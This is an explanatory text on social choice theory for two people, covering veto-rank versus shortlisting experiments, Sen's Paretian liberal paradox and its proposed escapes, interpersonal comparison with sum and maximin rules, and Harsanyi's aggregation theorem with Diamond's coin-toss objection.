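At most half of the players were honest under veto-rank, and many of the others chose the reports that would have worked best against an honest partner. But some misreports may have been generous. When the two players' rankings were abcde and cbade, some players ranked the compromise b above their own favourite.

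When the rankings were exact opposites, practice reduced bad results under veto-rank, from 41% when students faced these rankings at the start of the session to 11% when they faced them at the end. For the other three pairs of rankings, bad results became slightly more common with experience, which suggests that the procedure was at fault, not just the students' understanding of it.

Shortlisting did better in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the third. Two players together earned only three to five cents more per round with shortlisting, excluding the opposite rankings, where the total payment is always the same.

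These results may also overstate dishonesty between people who know less about each other, since they would find it harder to tell which lie would help them. De Clippel and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Bloom and Cavanagh that honesty is an equilibrium under veto-rank if each side considers every ranking by the other equally likely.

Shortlisting did worst, compared with what the theory predicts, when the rankings were abcde and cbade. A selfish first player should name a, d and e, and the second player should then pick a, which is worth 50 cents to them. Instead, some second players picked d or e, which left both players with 25 cents or nothing. Almost all the bad results with these rankings came from such choices. When the second player's ranking was bacde, second players rarely responded to the same shortlist this way. De Clippel and colleagues attribute the difference to what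 else the first player could have offered. With bacde, the only real alternative was the second player's favourite, but with cbade, the first player had passed over b, which both ranked second. Many first players seem to have expected second players to reject a, since 42% of them put b on the list.

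## Personal rights against mutual benefit

People's honest preferences can include views about things that aren't their business, such as what a friend reads in bed or what colour the friend's bedroom walls should be. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with the common complaint that majority decisions are illiberal because they can overrule people's personal choices. He proved that no rule can protect even one personal choice for each of two people and also meet the Pareto condition at every profile.

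### One protected choice each

A person is *decisive* over two options, x and y, if the group ranking puts the one they prefer above the other, regardless of the second person's preference. Sen's condition of *minimal liberty* requires at least two people each to be decisive over at least one pair of options, which in a group of two means both people.

*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) explains the same idea in terms of choices. If you are decisive over x and y and prefer x, the group must never choose y when x is available. The two options should differ only in something private to you, such as whether your walls are pink or white. The condition is weak because it requires only one such pair, whereas a dictator is decisive over every pair.

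Sen's example concerns a single copy of a novel and two people whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it, so his ranking is cab. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from knowing that Prude had to, so his ranking is abc.

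1. Options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads the book. Lewd is decisive over them and prefers b, so b is above c.
2. Options a and c differ only in whether Prude reads it. Prude is decisive over them and prefers c, so c is above a.
3. Both people prefer a to b, so by the Pareto condition a is above b.

The group ranking therefore puts a above b, b above c, and c above a. If Prude reads the book, he does so against his will. If nobody reads it, Lewd doesn't get his choice about his own reading. If Lewd reads it, both would prefer that Prude read it instead.

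The proof also works for other pairs. If both people are decisive over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it. If the first person is decisive over a and b and the second over c and d, a cycle arises when the first ranks the options d, a, b, c and the second ranks them b, c, d, a. The group must then rank a above b because the first person does, b above c because both do, c above d because the second person does, and d above a because both do.

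The argument doesn't assume Arrow's independence, because it uses a single profile and so doesn't depend on what the rule would do if the rankings changed. It doesn't need a transitive group ranking either, only some option that no other option beats. So Sen's way of avoiding Arrow's theorem, which was to let c tie with both a and b even if a is above b, doesn't help here.

In the book example, only two of the 36 profiles for three options cause the problem: the one above and the one in which Prude and Lewd swap attitudes. But a rule has to handle every profile, and people sometimes care more about each other's private lives than about their own.

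### Rights that come before the ranking

Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't belong in a group ranking. People first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and the group then chooses among the remaining options. Prude declines to read the book, which removes a. Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, which removes c. Only b is left, so the group has nothing to rank.

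This avoids the cycle, because nobody compares b with a. But Lewd now has the book, although both people would prefer Prude to have it. Nozick's position is consistent. He accepts Sen's conclusion that one of the conditions must be dropped, and he drops Pareto efficiency as a requirement on the final result.

*On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003) discusses a similar proposal that M. J. Farrell made in 1976. Farrell thought that a group has no choice to make between two options that differ only in one person's private affairs. He would put such options in the same class and let the group choose only between classes. In the book example, c belongs with a because they differ only in what Prude reads, and with b because they differ only in what Lewd reads. All three options end up in one class, so the group has nothing to decide.

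*Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers rights that people agree on in advance, in a constitution. If they have chosen well which actions to protect, conflicts with efficiency will be unlikely and the losses small. That seems a fair defence of letting people choose their own books, even when the result is inefficient. This defence is weaker where many people have strong views about what others do, since conflicts would then be more common.

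### Giving up a right that does no good

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should keep their rights but be able to waive them. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, the outcome moves from a to c. Lewd can then use his own right to move it from c to b, which Prude likes less than a. Prude therefore waives his right. That leaves a above b and b above c, so Prude reads the book. Gibbard proved that waivable rights of this kind are always compatible with the Pareto condition.

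The difficulty is that the rule removes Prude's protection because he would gain by giving it up, whether or not he has agreed to. He might dislike the thought of Lewd reading the book and still think Lewd's reading is no reason to change his own.

Julian Blau suggested a different test in 1975, based on whether people are meddling. Prude prefers c to a and a to b, so he must care more about the difference between c and b, which concerns Lewd's reading, than about the difference between c and a, which concerns his own. The same reasoning shows that Lewd cares more about Prude's reading than about his own. We can tell this from the rankings, without any ratings. Blau proposed weakening the rights of meddlers, but it seems harsh for Lewd to lose a say over his own reading because he also has opinions about Prude's.

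*The Distribution of Rights in Society* finds neither proposal completely satisfactory and offers other weakened kinds of right. It acknowledges that these also have deficiencies, so the choice depends on which deficiencies do the least damage.

### A contract between Prude and Lewd

Perhaps Prude and Lewd could agree that only Prude will read the book. In the version of the story in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd hopes that the book will corrupt Prude, while Prude thinks it less dangerous in his own hands than in Lewd's. Both want the agreement, though they expect different things from it. On this view, making a contract is one way of using their rights, and preventing them from making one would restrict their liberty.

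Sen answers that they would then have to keep the contract. Suppose there are two copies, so that both can read the book. Prude likes this least of all and Lewd likes it best. The table shows how each of them ranks the results.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | 2nd choice for both |
| **Prude doesn't read** | 3rd choice for both | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

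Prude is better off not reading the book, and Lewd is better off reading it, whatever the other does. So without a contract, only Lewd reads it, which is the third choice of both. They could get their second choice by agreeing that only Prude will read it, but each would gain by breaking the contract.

Someone would therefore have to police the contract by checking that Prude was really reading the book and that Lewd was not reading it in secret. Sen regards this supervision as a threat to liberty in itself. He also doubts that people who respect each other's private lives would want such a contract.

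The point about policing is convincing for reading, but less so for agreements that are easy to check or that are made between friends who keep their promises. Even when an agreement would be kept, it doesn't provide the rule that Sen proved impossible, because if the contract binds Prude, his preference for not reading no longer settles whether he reads.

Harel and Nitzan suggested in 1987 that people could trade the rights themselves. If Prude and Lewd swap theirs, Prude decides whether Lewd reads the book and puts c above b, while Lewd decides whether Prude reads it and puts a above c. Both prefer a to b, so a wins and there is no cycle. However, each now controls what the other reads, which the rights were supposed to prevent. Gotoh and colleagues deny that this trade should be called libertarian.

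### Rights as permitted actions

In *Individual Rights Revisited*, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argue that Sen's condition often misdescribes rights. They replace it with a *game form*, which lists the actions open to each person and the result of every combination of actions, without mentioning preferences. On this view, your right to choose between two shirts means that you are allowed to put on either one.

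In Pattanaik and Xu's main example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. They dress at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants. In the table, "white, blue" means the first person wears white and the second wears blue.

| Result | First person's ranking | Second person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| white, white | 1st | 3rd |
| white, blue | 3rd | 1st |
| blue, white | 4th | 2nd |
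| blue, blue | 2nd | 4th |

Suppose both people are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad. For each person, white can lead at worst to their third choice and blue to their fourth, so both wear white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the first wore white. If the second person is decisive over those two outcomes, the result violates Sen's condition, even though both people chose their own shirts without interference.

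If they had instead been optimists who looked only at the best case, the first would have worn white and the second blue. The same preferences can therefore lead to different results, depending on how people handle uncertainty. A rule in the usual sense can't represent this, because it gives each profile one fixed result.

Pattanaik and Xu attribute the problem to requiring that a decisive person's preference prevail whatever other options are available. They consider a weaker right that applies only when x and y are the sole options. If the first person has only a white shirt, and the second knows this, the second will wear whichever shirt they prefer with it, so the right and free choice give the same result. The weaker right also removes the cycle in the book example, since no right applies when all three options are available. But for the same reason, it doesn't protect Prude in that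 case, where he needs it.

Game forms also have a weakness, because they leave out motives. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because the worker is Muslim. As Pattanaik and Xu point out, a list of permitted actions can't express this rule without referring to the employer's motive.

Sen replied in 1992, in a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." He thought the important question was how a society decides which actions to permit, and that the link with his own approach would reappear there.

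*On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) gives the example of a smoker and a non-smoker sharing a train compartment. If the railway lets passengers smoke freely, the smoker lights a cigarette and the non-smoker leaves, which is the smoker's favourite result. If smoking requires the other passenger's permission, the non-smoker refuses and stays, which is the non-smoker's favourite. Both passengers choose freely among their permitted actions in each case, but the railway's choice of rule has already determined whose favourite result occurs.

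The conflict with efficiency also remains. With two copies of the novel, Prude and Lewd each have the right to read it or not, and by using that right they reach a result that both like less than another possible one. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura better explain what it means to respect someone's choice of shirt, but their account doesn't guarantee that free choices will be good for both people.

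### What is joint, and whose business it is

Before two friends can apply any rule, they must decide what it covers. Gotoh and colleagues separate uncontroversially private matters, such as shirt colours and sleeping positions, from those in which people's actions affect each other, such as smoking in a shared space. Marriage is another example of the second kind, since Ann can't marry Edwin unless he agrees. For the friends, the choice of restaurant is a joint matter, but what each of them orders is probably private unless they share every dish.

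Even the book in Sen's example is a doubtful case of a personal decision. With a single copy, Prude and Lewd can't both decide independently whether to read it, and Pattanaik and Xu describe the problem as one of allocating a scarce good. If the book belongs to Lewd, it seems natural to let him read it. If it belongs to both, who reads it first is as much a joint decision as where to have dinner. Farrell recognised that drawing the line between personal and joint decisions involves value judgements and could be a major political dispute. The rule can't draw that line for the friends, because they have to list the options before they can apply it.

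They must also decide whether to count preferences about the other person's life. Economists who evaluate laws normally do. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that these economists measure how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, which can include preferences about what other people read.

Sen and Kotaro Suzumura proposed leaving this decision to the people themselves. A *liberal individual*, in their sense, asks the rule to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with other people's choices about their own affairs. Craven (1982) applies this idea to Sen's example. If Prude is liberal, he doesn't ask the rule to count his preference for c over b, because that concerns Lewd's reading. He still wants it to count his preference for c over a, so he can't also ask it to count a over b, since the two together would put c above b. Without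 his support for a over b, the Pareto condition no longer applies to that pair, and Lewd reads the book. Only one of the two needs to be liberal, and the same argument works if that person is Lewd.

This seems the most attractive way out for two people who respect each other, but it makes each person's liberty depend on somebody's restraint. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines Philip Pettit's view that people are free only if they don't need others' goodwill, and finds that this view fits poorly with escapes from the paradox that limit which preferences people may have. Sen (1996) later wrote that the paradox bears on what we should mean by "preference" and "unanimity" when people's lives are interdependent.

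Some preferences about other people are considerate rather than meddlesome. Suppose one friend ranks the restaurants abc by taste and the other ranks them bac, but the first reports bac because the second would enjoy the Burmese restaurant so much. If the rule counts this reported ranking, b wins, and a friend who is considerate every week never gets to eat Armenian food. If the rule counts only tastes, a and b tie, and a coin toss may send them to a, although both friends, all things considered, would rather go to b.

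## Strength of preference and comparison between people

When two friends disagree about two restaurants, their rankings can't show which of them minds more. The friends could simply ask each other, and ratings are a way of recording the answers. Suppose they rate five restaurants from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
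| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings come from *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026), which gave them to language models and treats the two people's scales as comparable. The *sum rule*, often called utilitarian, chooses C, the option with the highest total. The *maximin rule* chooses D, the option whose lower rating is highest.

Only C and D are serious candidates, because both friends prefer C to A and D to E, and D is as good as B for the first friend and better for the second. Going to D instead of C would raise the first friend's rating by 3 and lower the second friend's by 5. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how a point for the first friend compares with a point for the second.

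### Why ratings alone are not enough

Sen showed in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that Arrow's theorem still holds when people report cardinal preferences, as long as we can't compare one person's ratings with the other's. Such ratings are like temperatures, which we can give in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of one friend's ratings by the same positive number, or adding the same number to them all, doesn't change which differences matter more to that friend. A rule should therefore give the same result if we rescale either friend's ratings this way, or both friends' ratings in different ways.

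Sen also kept independence, which here means that the group's order of C and D depends only on the ratings of C and D. The first friend rates them 1 and 4, and the second rates them 9 and 4. Now imagine that the first friend hardly cares and rates them 3 and 4, while the second cares a great deal and rates them 10 and 0. This looks like a different case, but we can turn the old ratings into the new ones:

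1. Add 8 to the first friend's ratings and divide by 3. The ratings 1 and 4 become 3 and 4.
2. Double the second friend's ratings and subtract 8. The ratings 9 and 4 become 10 and 0.

The rule must therefore order C and D the same way in both cases. The same argument applies to any ratings that leave each friend's preference between C and D unchanged, so the rule's ordering of C and D can depend only on which of the two each friend prefers. This is Arrow's independence condition again, and by his theorem one friend is a dictator.

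*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) points out that comparing one person's gains requires at least three ratings. We can tell that the first friend cares three times as much about the step from C to D as about the step from C to E, but this uses the rating of E, which independence excludes when we order C and D.

The friends can avoid the impossibility result either by using their opinions of other restaurants, as the Borda rule does, or by comparing one friend's ratings with the other's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider the second approach the most promising.

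### Comparing gains and comparing levels

An *interpersonal comparison* can concern gains and losses, or levels of welfare. "You would lose more than I would gain if we went to D" compares a loss with a gain, while "I would have a worse evening at C than you would" compares levels. We can sometimes make one kind of comparison without being able to make the other. You may be sure that a friend with a bad cold will enjoy dinner less than you will, wherever you go, and still not know which of you cares more about the choice of restaurant.

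The table shows which rules remain if we keep independence and anonymity and add *strong Pareto*. Strong Pareto requires one option to rank above another if it is better for one person and at least as good for the other.

| What we can compare between people | Changes to the ratings that lose no information | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply each person's ratings by any positive number and add any number, separately for each | None |
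| Gains and losses | Multiply both people's ratings by the same positive number, and add any number to each | The sum rule |
| Levels | Any change that keeps all ten ratings in the same order | Leximin, or its opposite, which favours the better-off |
| Both | Multiply both people's ratings by the same positive number, and add the same number to both | The sum rule, leximin and others |

d'Aspremont and Gevers proved the results for gains and for levels. For two people, both proofs are short.

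Suppose first that we can compare only gains and losses between the friends. Imagine a sixth restaurant, F, which the first friend rates 4 and the second rates 6. It has the same total as C, which they rate 1 and 9. We can subtract 1 from all the first friend's ratings and 6 from all the second's without losing information, because every gain and loss stays the same. C's ratings are now 0 and 3, and F's are 3 and 0. Exchanging the friends would exchange C and F, so a rule that treats the friends alike must rank the two restaurants equally, since independence and strong Pareto together imply that it can't favour an option by name. F is better than D for the second friend and equally good for the first, so F ranks above D, and so does C. The same method shows that the option with the higher total always ranks higher.

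Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that if we don't require anonymity, we can multiply one friend's ratings by a fixed weight before adding. He also proves that two people can use the sum rule without any numbers, because they only need to know whether one person's gain is larger than the other's loss. With three people this isn't always enough, because one person's gain may be larger than either of the other two people's losses but smaller than those losses together.

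*Leximin* is a version of maximin that breaks ties. It compares two options by their lower ratings and, if these are equal, by their higher ones. For example, the lower rating is 2 for both B and E, so maximin ties them, even though B is better for the first friend and no worse for the second. Leximin ranks B above E. Its ranking of the five restaurants is D, B, E, C, A, so C, the sum rule's winner, comes fourth.

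To see why leximin follows from comparing levels alone, suppose one option has ratings (1, 9) and another has (3, 5). The rule can use only the order of these four numbers, so it must give the same result whenever one option's ratings both lie between the other's. The result can't be a tie, because (1, 9) would then tie with both (3, 5) and (2, 5), although strong Pareto ranks (3, 5) above (2, 5). So either the option with the higher minimum always wins, or the option with the higher maximum does. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude the second possibility with a condition they call minimal equity, which leaves leximin.

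Peter Hammond had reached leximin in 1976 by assuming this kind of equity. He required that when two people disagree and one is worse off under both options, the worse-off person's preference wins. His *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) showed that if a rule based on levels and independence favours the worse-off of two people whenever everyone else is indifferent, it must follow leximin for the whole society.

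If we can compare both gains and levels, more rules are available to two people than to a larger group. For three or more people, also requiring the rule to ignore the welfare levels of people unaffected by a choice leaves little besides the sum rule and leximin. Blackorby and Bossert note that for two people this requirement already follows from strong Pareto, so it excludes no additional rules. The friends could, for example, count the lower rating twice and the higher rating once. C would then score 11 and D 12.

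Roberts sees a limitation in all such rules. Suppose we judge ratings of 8 and 14 to be exactly as good as 10 and 10. We must then judge 9 and 12, and 6 and 18, to be exactly as good as 10 and 10 too, because changing the common scale turns one case into another. A two-point gain for the better-off person therefore always offsets a one-point loss for the worse-off person, however unequal they already are. Someone who finds inequality more objectionable as it grows needs more information, such as a fixed level of welfare that counts as adequate.

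### The same ratings on different scales

Changing the scales shows what the two rules assume. Only C and D ever win, so the table leaves out the other restaurants.

| Ratings used | Totals for C and D | Sum rule | Lower ratings for C and D | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10, 8 | C | 1, 4 | D |
| Each person's ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1.25, 1.29 | D | 0.25, 0.29 | D |
| Square roots of all ratings | 4, 4 | C and D tie | 1, 2 | D |
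| Second person's ratings divided by nine | 2, 4.44 | D | 1, 0.44 | C |
| First person's ratings raised by 4 | 14, 12 | C | 5, 4 | C |

Rescaling each friend's ratings to run from 0 to 1 treats the distance between best and worst as equally important to both friends. The first friend's ratings span 4 points and the second's span 7, so one of the second friend's points counts for four-sevenths of one of the first friend's. After rescaling, the second friend's loss of 5 points is slightly smaller than the first friend's gain of 3.

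Taking square roots keeps the ratings in the same order but drops the assumption that equal steps on the original scale are equally important. A rise from 1 to 4 now counts as much as a rise from 4 to 9, so C and D tie under the sum rule. Maximin still picks D because it uses only the order of the ratings.

Dividing the second friend's ratings by nine means treating their 9 as an evening no better than the first friend's 1. This makes the second friend's gains much smaller, so the sum rule switches to D. It also makes the second friend the worse-off one at D, so maximin switches to C. The two rules swap choices even though neither friend's opinion of any restaurant has changed.

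Raising all of the first friend's ratings by 4 means treating that friend as happier with every option than first assumed. Each friend's gains and losses from switching between options stay the same, so the sum rule makes the same choice. Maximin now picks C because the second friend would be worse off than the first at D.

### Giving both people the same range

Rescaling both friends' ratings to run from 0 to 1 is a form of *normalisation*. It gives each friend the same maximum influence, and neither can gain by multiplying all their ratings by ten. It seems a reasonable default when neither friend knows how the other uses numbers, since someone who never gives more than a 4 may just be a strict judge.

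But a small range of ratings may also be sincere. If one friend would be happy anywhere and the other would be miserable at most of the restaurants, normalisation hides the difference that the ratings were supposed to reveal. And if there are only two options and the friends disagree, each friend's normalised ratings are 1 for one option and 0 for the other, so they contain no more information than votes and the result is always a tie.

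With more options, restaurants that nobody would choose can determine which one wins. In the example, D wins because the gap between C and D is 75% of the first friend's range and only 71% of the second's. If B and E, the second friend's least favourite restaurants, both close, that friend's ratings run from 4 to 9. The gap is then the second friend's whole range, and C beats D by 1.25 to 1. Independence rules out this influence, so normalisation violates independence, which is how it avoids Sen's result without comparing the friends' welfare.

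Normalisation doesn't prevent dishonest ratings either. With all five restaurants open, the second friend can exaggerate without using large numbers, by claiming to like the compromise, D, as little as B and E. D's normalised total then falls from 1.29 to 1, and C wins.

### Facts, value judgements or neither

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that economists had no scientific basis for comparing people's satisfaction. Roberts reports that Robbins called such comparisons meaningless, and that this idea still influences economics. Roberts thinks some comparisons are easier to understand than others. Most of us know what it means for one person to be better off than another, but "three times as well off" is less clear.

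Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks economists did great harm by uncritically applying logical positivism, a philosophy that dismissed statements nobody could test, to questions of welfare. He also thinks it led Arrow to adopt his independence condition. This is a fair reply to the claim that comparisons between people are meaningless, but it doesn't show how to make them accurately.

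Others treat comparisons between people as ordinary factual judgements. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that we can imagine ourselves in another person's position, and that people with similar circumstances and reactions probably get similar satisfaction. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Yew-Kwang Ng proposes using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit, an idea taken from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If the second friend would notice fifty steps between D and C and the first only ten, the second has more at stake by this measure. However, the second friend might only be better at noticing small differences.

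Whether there are facts about how two people's welfare compares may depend on what welfare is. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues against the theory that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. On that theory, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants, whether or not they feel any satisfaction, so comparing how much two friends enjoy their dinners would not show which of them is better off.

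As Jake Nebel explains, the philosopher John Broome thinks that when we judge whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are at the same time comparing the benefits. On this view, the friends can't first measure their gains neutrally and then decide how much weight each gain deserves.

Sen looked for a position between complete comparison and none. He observed that we may be unable to measure the happiness of Romans, but we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. He proposed allowing a range of exchange rates between people's ratings and ranking one option above another only if every rate in the range supports that ranking.

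In the example, C has the higher total whenever one of the second friend's points is worth more than 0.6 of one of the first friend's. If the friends agree that the rate is between 0.7 and 1.5, C wins whatever the exact number. If they can only agree on a range from 0.5 to 2, Sen's method leaves C and D unranked. Sen's method seems the most useful approach for two people who know each other well, because they need only a rough comparison and can see when it is too rough to rank the options.

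Roberts describes a bolder alternative, estimating what we don't know. Rankings alone give us no reason to think that one friend's step from one place to the next is larger than the other's. If we therefore count every step as equal, we get the Borda rule, which we can read as a best guess at which option has the highest total. The guess can be wrong. If restaurants that a friend rates equally share their Borda points, D beats C by 6 to 5, although C has the higher total on the original ratings.

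Money can also serve as a common scale. In Roberts's version, we ask what income would make each person as well off in some standard situation as they would be under a given option. But this assumes that people with equal incomes in that situation are equally well off, which may be false if one has expensive medical needs.

The friends may also disagree about the comparison, since each may sincerely believe that their own loss would be larger. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies methods for merging such conflicting judgements into one set. If the judgements cover only levels and differences, and the method meets some mild conditions, it must always adopt the same person's judgements, so Arrow's problem occurs even before the friends' preferences are combined.

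### What each rule can cost one person

Even if the friends agree on a common scale, both rules can give harsh results. Suppose the friends rate one restaurant 0 and 10, and another 5 and 4. The sum rule picks the first, by 10 to 9, although one friend would have the worst possible evening. The rule ignores how the ratings are divided between the friends, which d'Aspremont and Gevers trace to the information it uses. If we can compare only the friends' gains and losses, we can't tell which friend is worse off.

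Defenders of the sum rule reply that the ratings already include how much each friend would mind. When people divide money, for example, an extra pound usually matters less to someone who already has a lot, so equal shares give the highest total if the people are otherwise alike. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains Harsanyi's three arguments for adding people's welfare, including a theorem about choices under risk.

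Repeated choices provide another defence of the sum rule. Suppose the friends have the original ratings this week and swap them next week. If they go to C both times, each gets a 1 and a 9, for a total of 10, compared with 8 if they go to D both times. So both gain from the sum rule if they take turns having strong preferences. But if the second friend always has the strong preferences, the first gets a 1 every week.

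Maximin has the opposite problem. It ranks an option the two friends rate 1.1 and 1.1 above one they rate 1 and 9, although this gains one friend only a tenth of a point and loses the other almost eight. Rawls meant his similar principle for the basic institutions of a society, where being worse off affects a person's whole life. Priority for the worse-off is easier to defend there than in a choice of dinner, where the friend who has the worse evening may be better off overall.

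A defender can also say, correctly, that if we know only levels, we can't tell that the gain is tiny, but this defence is weak once the friends have a common scale. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that anyone who accepts comparisons should naturally accept comparisons of both gains and levels. The friends could then add the ratings, counting the lower one twice. They would still pick D over C in the original example, but would choose 1 and 9 over 1.1 and 1.1. Multiplying the two ratings, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining, gives the same two results. However, counting the lower rating twice is itself a judgement about fairness, and a different weight can change the choice between C and D. If the friends counted the lower rating only one and a half times, C would win by 10.5 to 10.

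## Risky options and differing beliefs

It isn't obvious what a friend's restaurant rating of 9 out of 10 measures, but choices between lotteries can give such numbers a definite meaning. Suppose a friend's ranking is abc, and they find getting b for certain exactly as good as a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c. If we set a at 1 and c at 0, b gets 0.9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that numbers like these can represent all of someone's preferences between lotteries, if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions. The person then always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities.

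### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a group which also chooses between lotteries in this way has to add up its members' utilities. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility.
2. The group's preferences between lotteries do too.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

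It follows that the group's utility for any option is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

A small example shows why. The first friend gives the Armenian restaurant (a) a utility of 1 and the Cuban one (c) 0, and the second friend does the reverse. Both give the Burmese restaurant (b) 0.9 and staying at home (h) 0. Compare two lotteries:

- a 50% chance of b and a 50% chance of h
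- a 45% chance of a, a 45% chance of c and a 10% chance of h

Each friend's expected utility is 0.45 in both, so the friends are indifferent between them, and the group must be too. We can set the group's utility for h at 0. Because the group follows expected utility, half its utility for b must then equal 45% of the sum of its utilities for a and c. Its utility for b is therefore 0.9 times that sum.

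We can do the same for any other option, and the weights on the two friends' utilities are always the group's utilities for a and c. Both weights are positive, because a and c are each better than h for one friend and no worse for the other. If the weights are equal, b wins with 1.8, against 1 for either favourite.

Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Harsanyi considered a single profile. If the friends' preferences change, his premises don't require the group to keep the same weights or to treat any pair of options the same way. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the third premise, the Pareto condition, only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

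### What the weights and the sum mean

The theorem doesn't determine which weights the friends should use. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities is itself meaningful. The friends still have to compare one person's gains with the other's.

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming either friend, complete with that friend's tastes. An observer who follows expected utility theory will choose the option with the highest average utility. According to *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he thought the argument required no additional ethical assumption.

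Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can fully imagine having another person's preferences. Alice may be able to take on some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's tastes, but probably not all. They also note that observers who choose their own probabilities of becoming each person will arrive at different weights. Even with equal chances, the observer has to judge whether being the first friend at a is better than being the second friend at c. The argument therefore can't replace a comparison of the two people's welfare, because it depends on one.

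Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum may not measure welfare. Someone who would accept b in place of a 90% chance of a may like b almost as much as a, or may dislike taking risks.

Suppose the friends' earlier ratings of restaurants C (1 and 9) and D (4 and 4) measure how well off each friend would be. If both friends are cautious, the utilities inferred from their choices between lotteries might be the square roots of these ratings. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the same for both restaurants, although C has more total welfare. A rule can therefore meet all his premises without being utilitarian in the usual sense.

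Harsanyi replied that someone who makes every decision by adding these utilities, but won't call them welfare, is only disguising their utilitarianism. Greaves offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that earlier utilitarians hadn't settled which of several possible scales they meant when they wrote about amounts of well-being. She thinks that Harsanyi was entitled to settle this using choices under risk, and that the dispute is about words.

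This answers the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it is still unclear why the friends' attitudes to gambling should affect a choice between C and D that involves no risk. They might reasonably prefer to ask each other directly how much they would enjoy each restaurant.

### Whether a coin toss is fairer

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the second premise. Suppose two people, A and B, both want a single concert ticket. We could give it to A or toss a coin for it. Most people think the toss is fairer because it gives B a chance.

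If getting the ticket is worth 1 to each of them and their weights are equal, giving it to A produces a total of 1. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is again 1 and Harsanyi's group must be indifferent between the two. This follows from the *independence axiom* of expected utility, which is unrelated to Arrow's independence. It implies that if the group finds two results equally good, any lottery between them is as good as either.

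One defence of this indifference is that exactly one person gets the ticket in either case, so the toss doesn't improve the result. Another is that a fuller description of the results should include how B feels about the way we choose. Losing a fair toss may feel better than losing because of favouritism, and if we include this in B's utility, the weighted sum can favour the toss. But then fairness counts only if somebody cares about it. If B doesn't mind how we choose, the sum again gives no reason to toss the coin, and many people would still think B deserved a chance.

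Preferring a coin toss also causes a problem once the coin has landed. Suppose A wins. Giving A the ticket now looks the same as giving it to A without a toss, so a group that prefers a toss should apparently toss again. The group can reasonably reply that B has already had a fair chance, but then its preferences depend on what has already happened as well as on what is still possible, as they do when friends take turns.

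Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, keep the Pareto condition and the individuals' expected utility but drop the independence axiom for the group. They replace it with two conditions for cases where the group finds two results equally good:

- A lottery that gives one result a one-third chance and the other two-thirds is exactly as good as the reverse, and the same holds for any other pair of probabilities.
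- If one person prefers the first result and another prefers the second, a fair coin toss is strictly better than either.

They prove that the group must then use a quadratic function of the expected utilities that favours balance. A simple example is the sum of the two expected utilities plus their product. Giving the ticket to A scores 1, a lottery with chances of one-third and two-thirds scores about 1.22, and a fair toss scores 1.25.

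Harsanyi argued in 1975 that valuing artificial lotteries leads to very counterintuitive policies, and this formula illustrates the problem. If the ticket is worth 10 to A and only 1 to B, the best lottery still gives B a 5% chance. Holding a lottery that A is almost certain to win seems pointless, and if B wins, most of the benefit is lost. Formulas that give balance less weight reduce this effect but don't remove the general trade-off.

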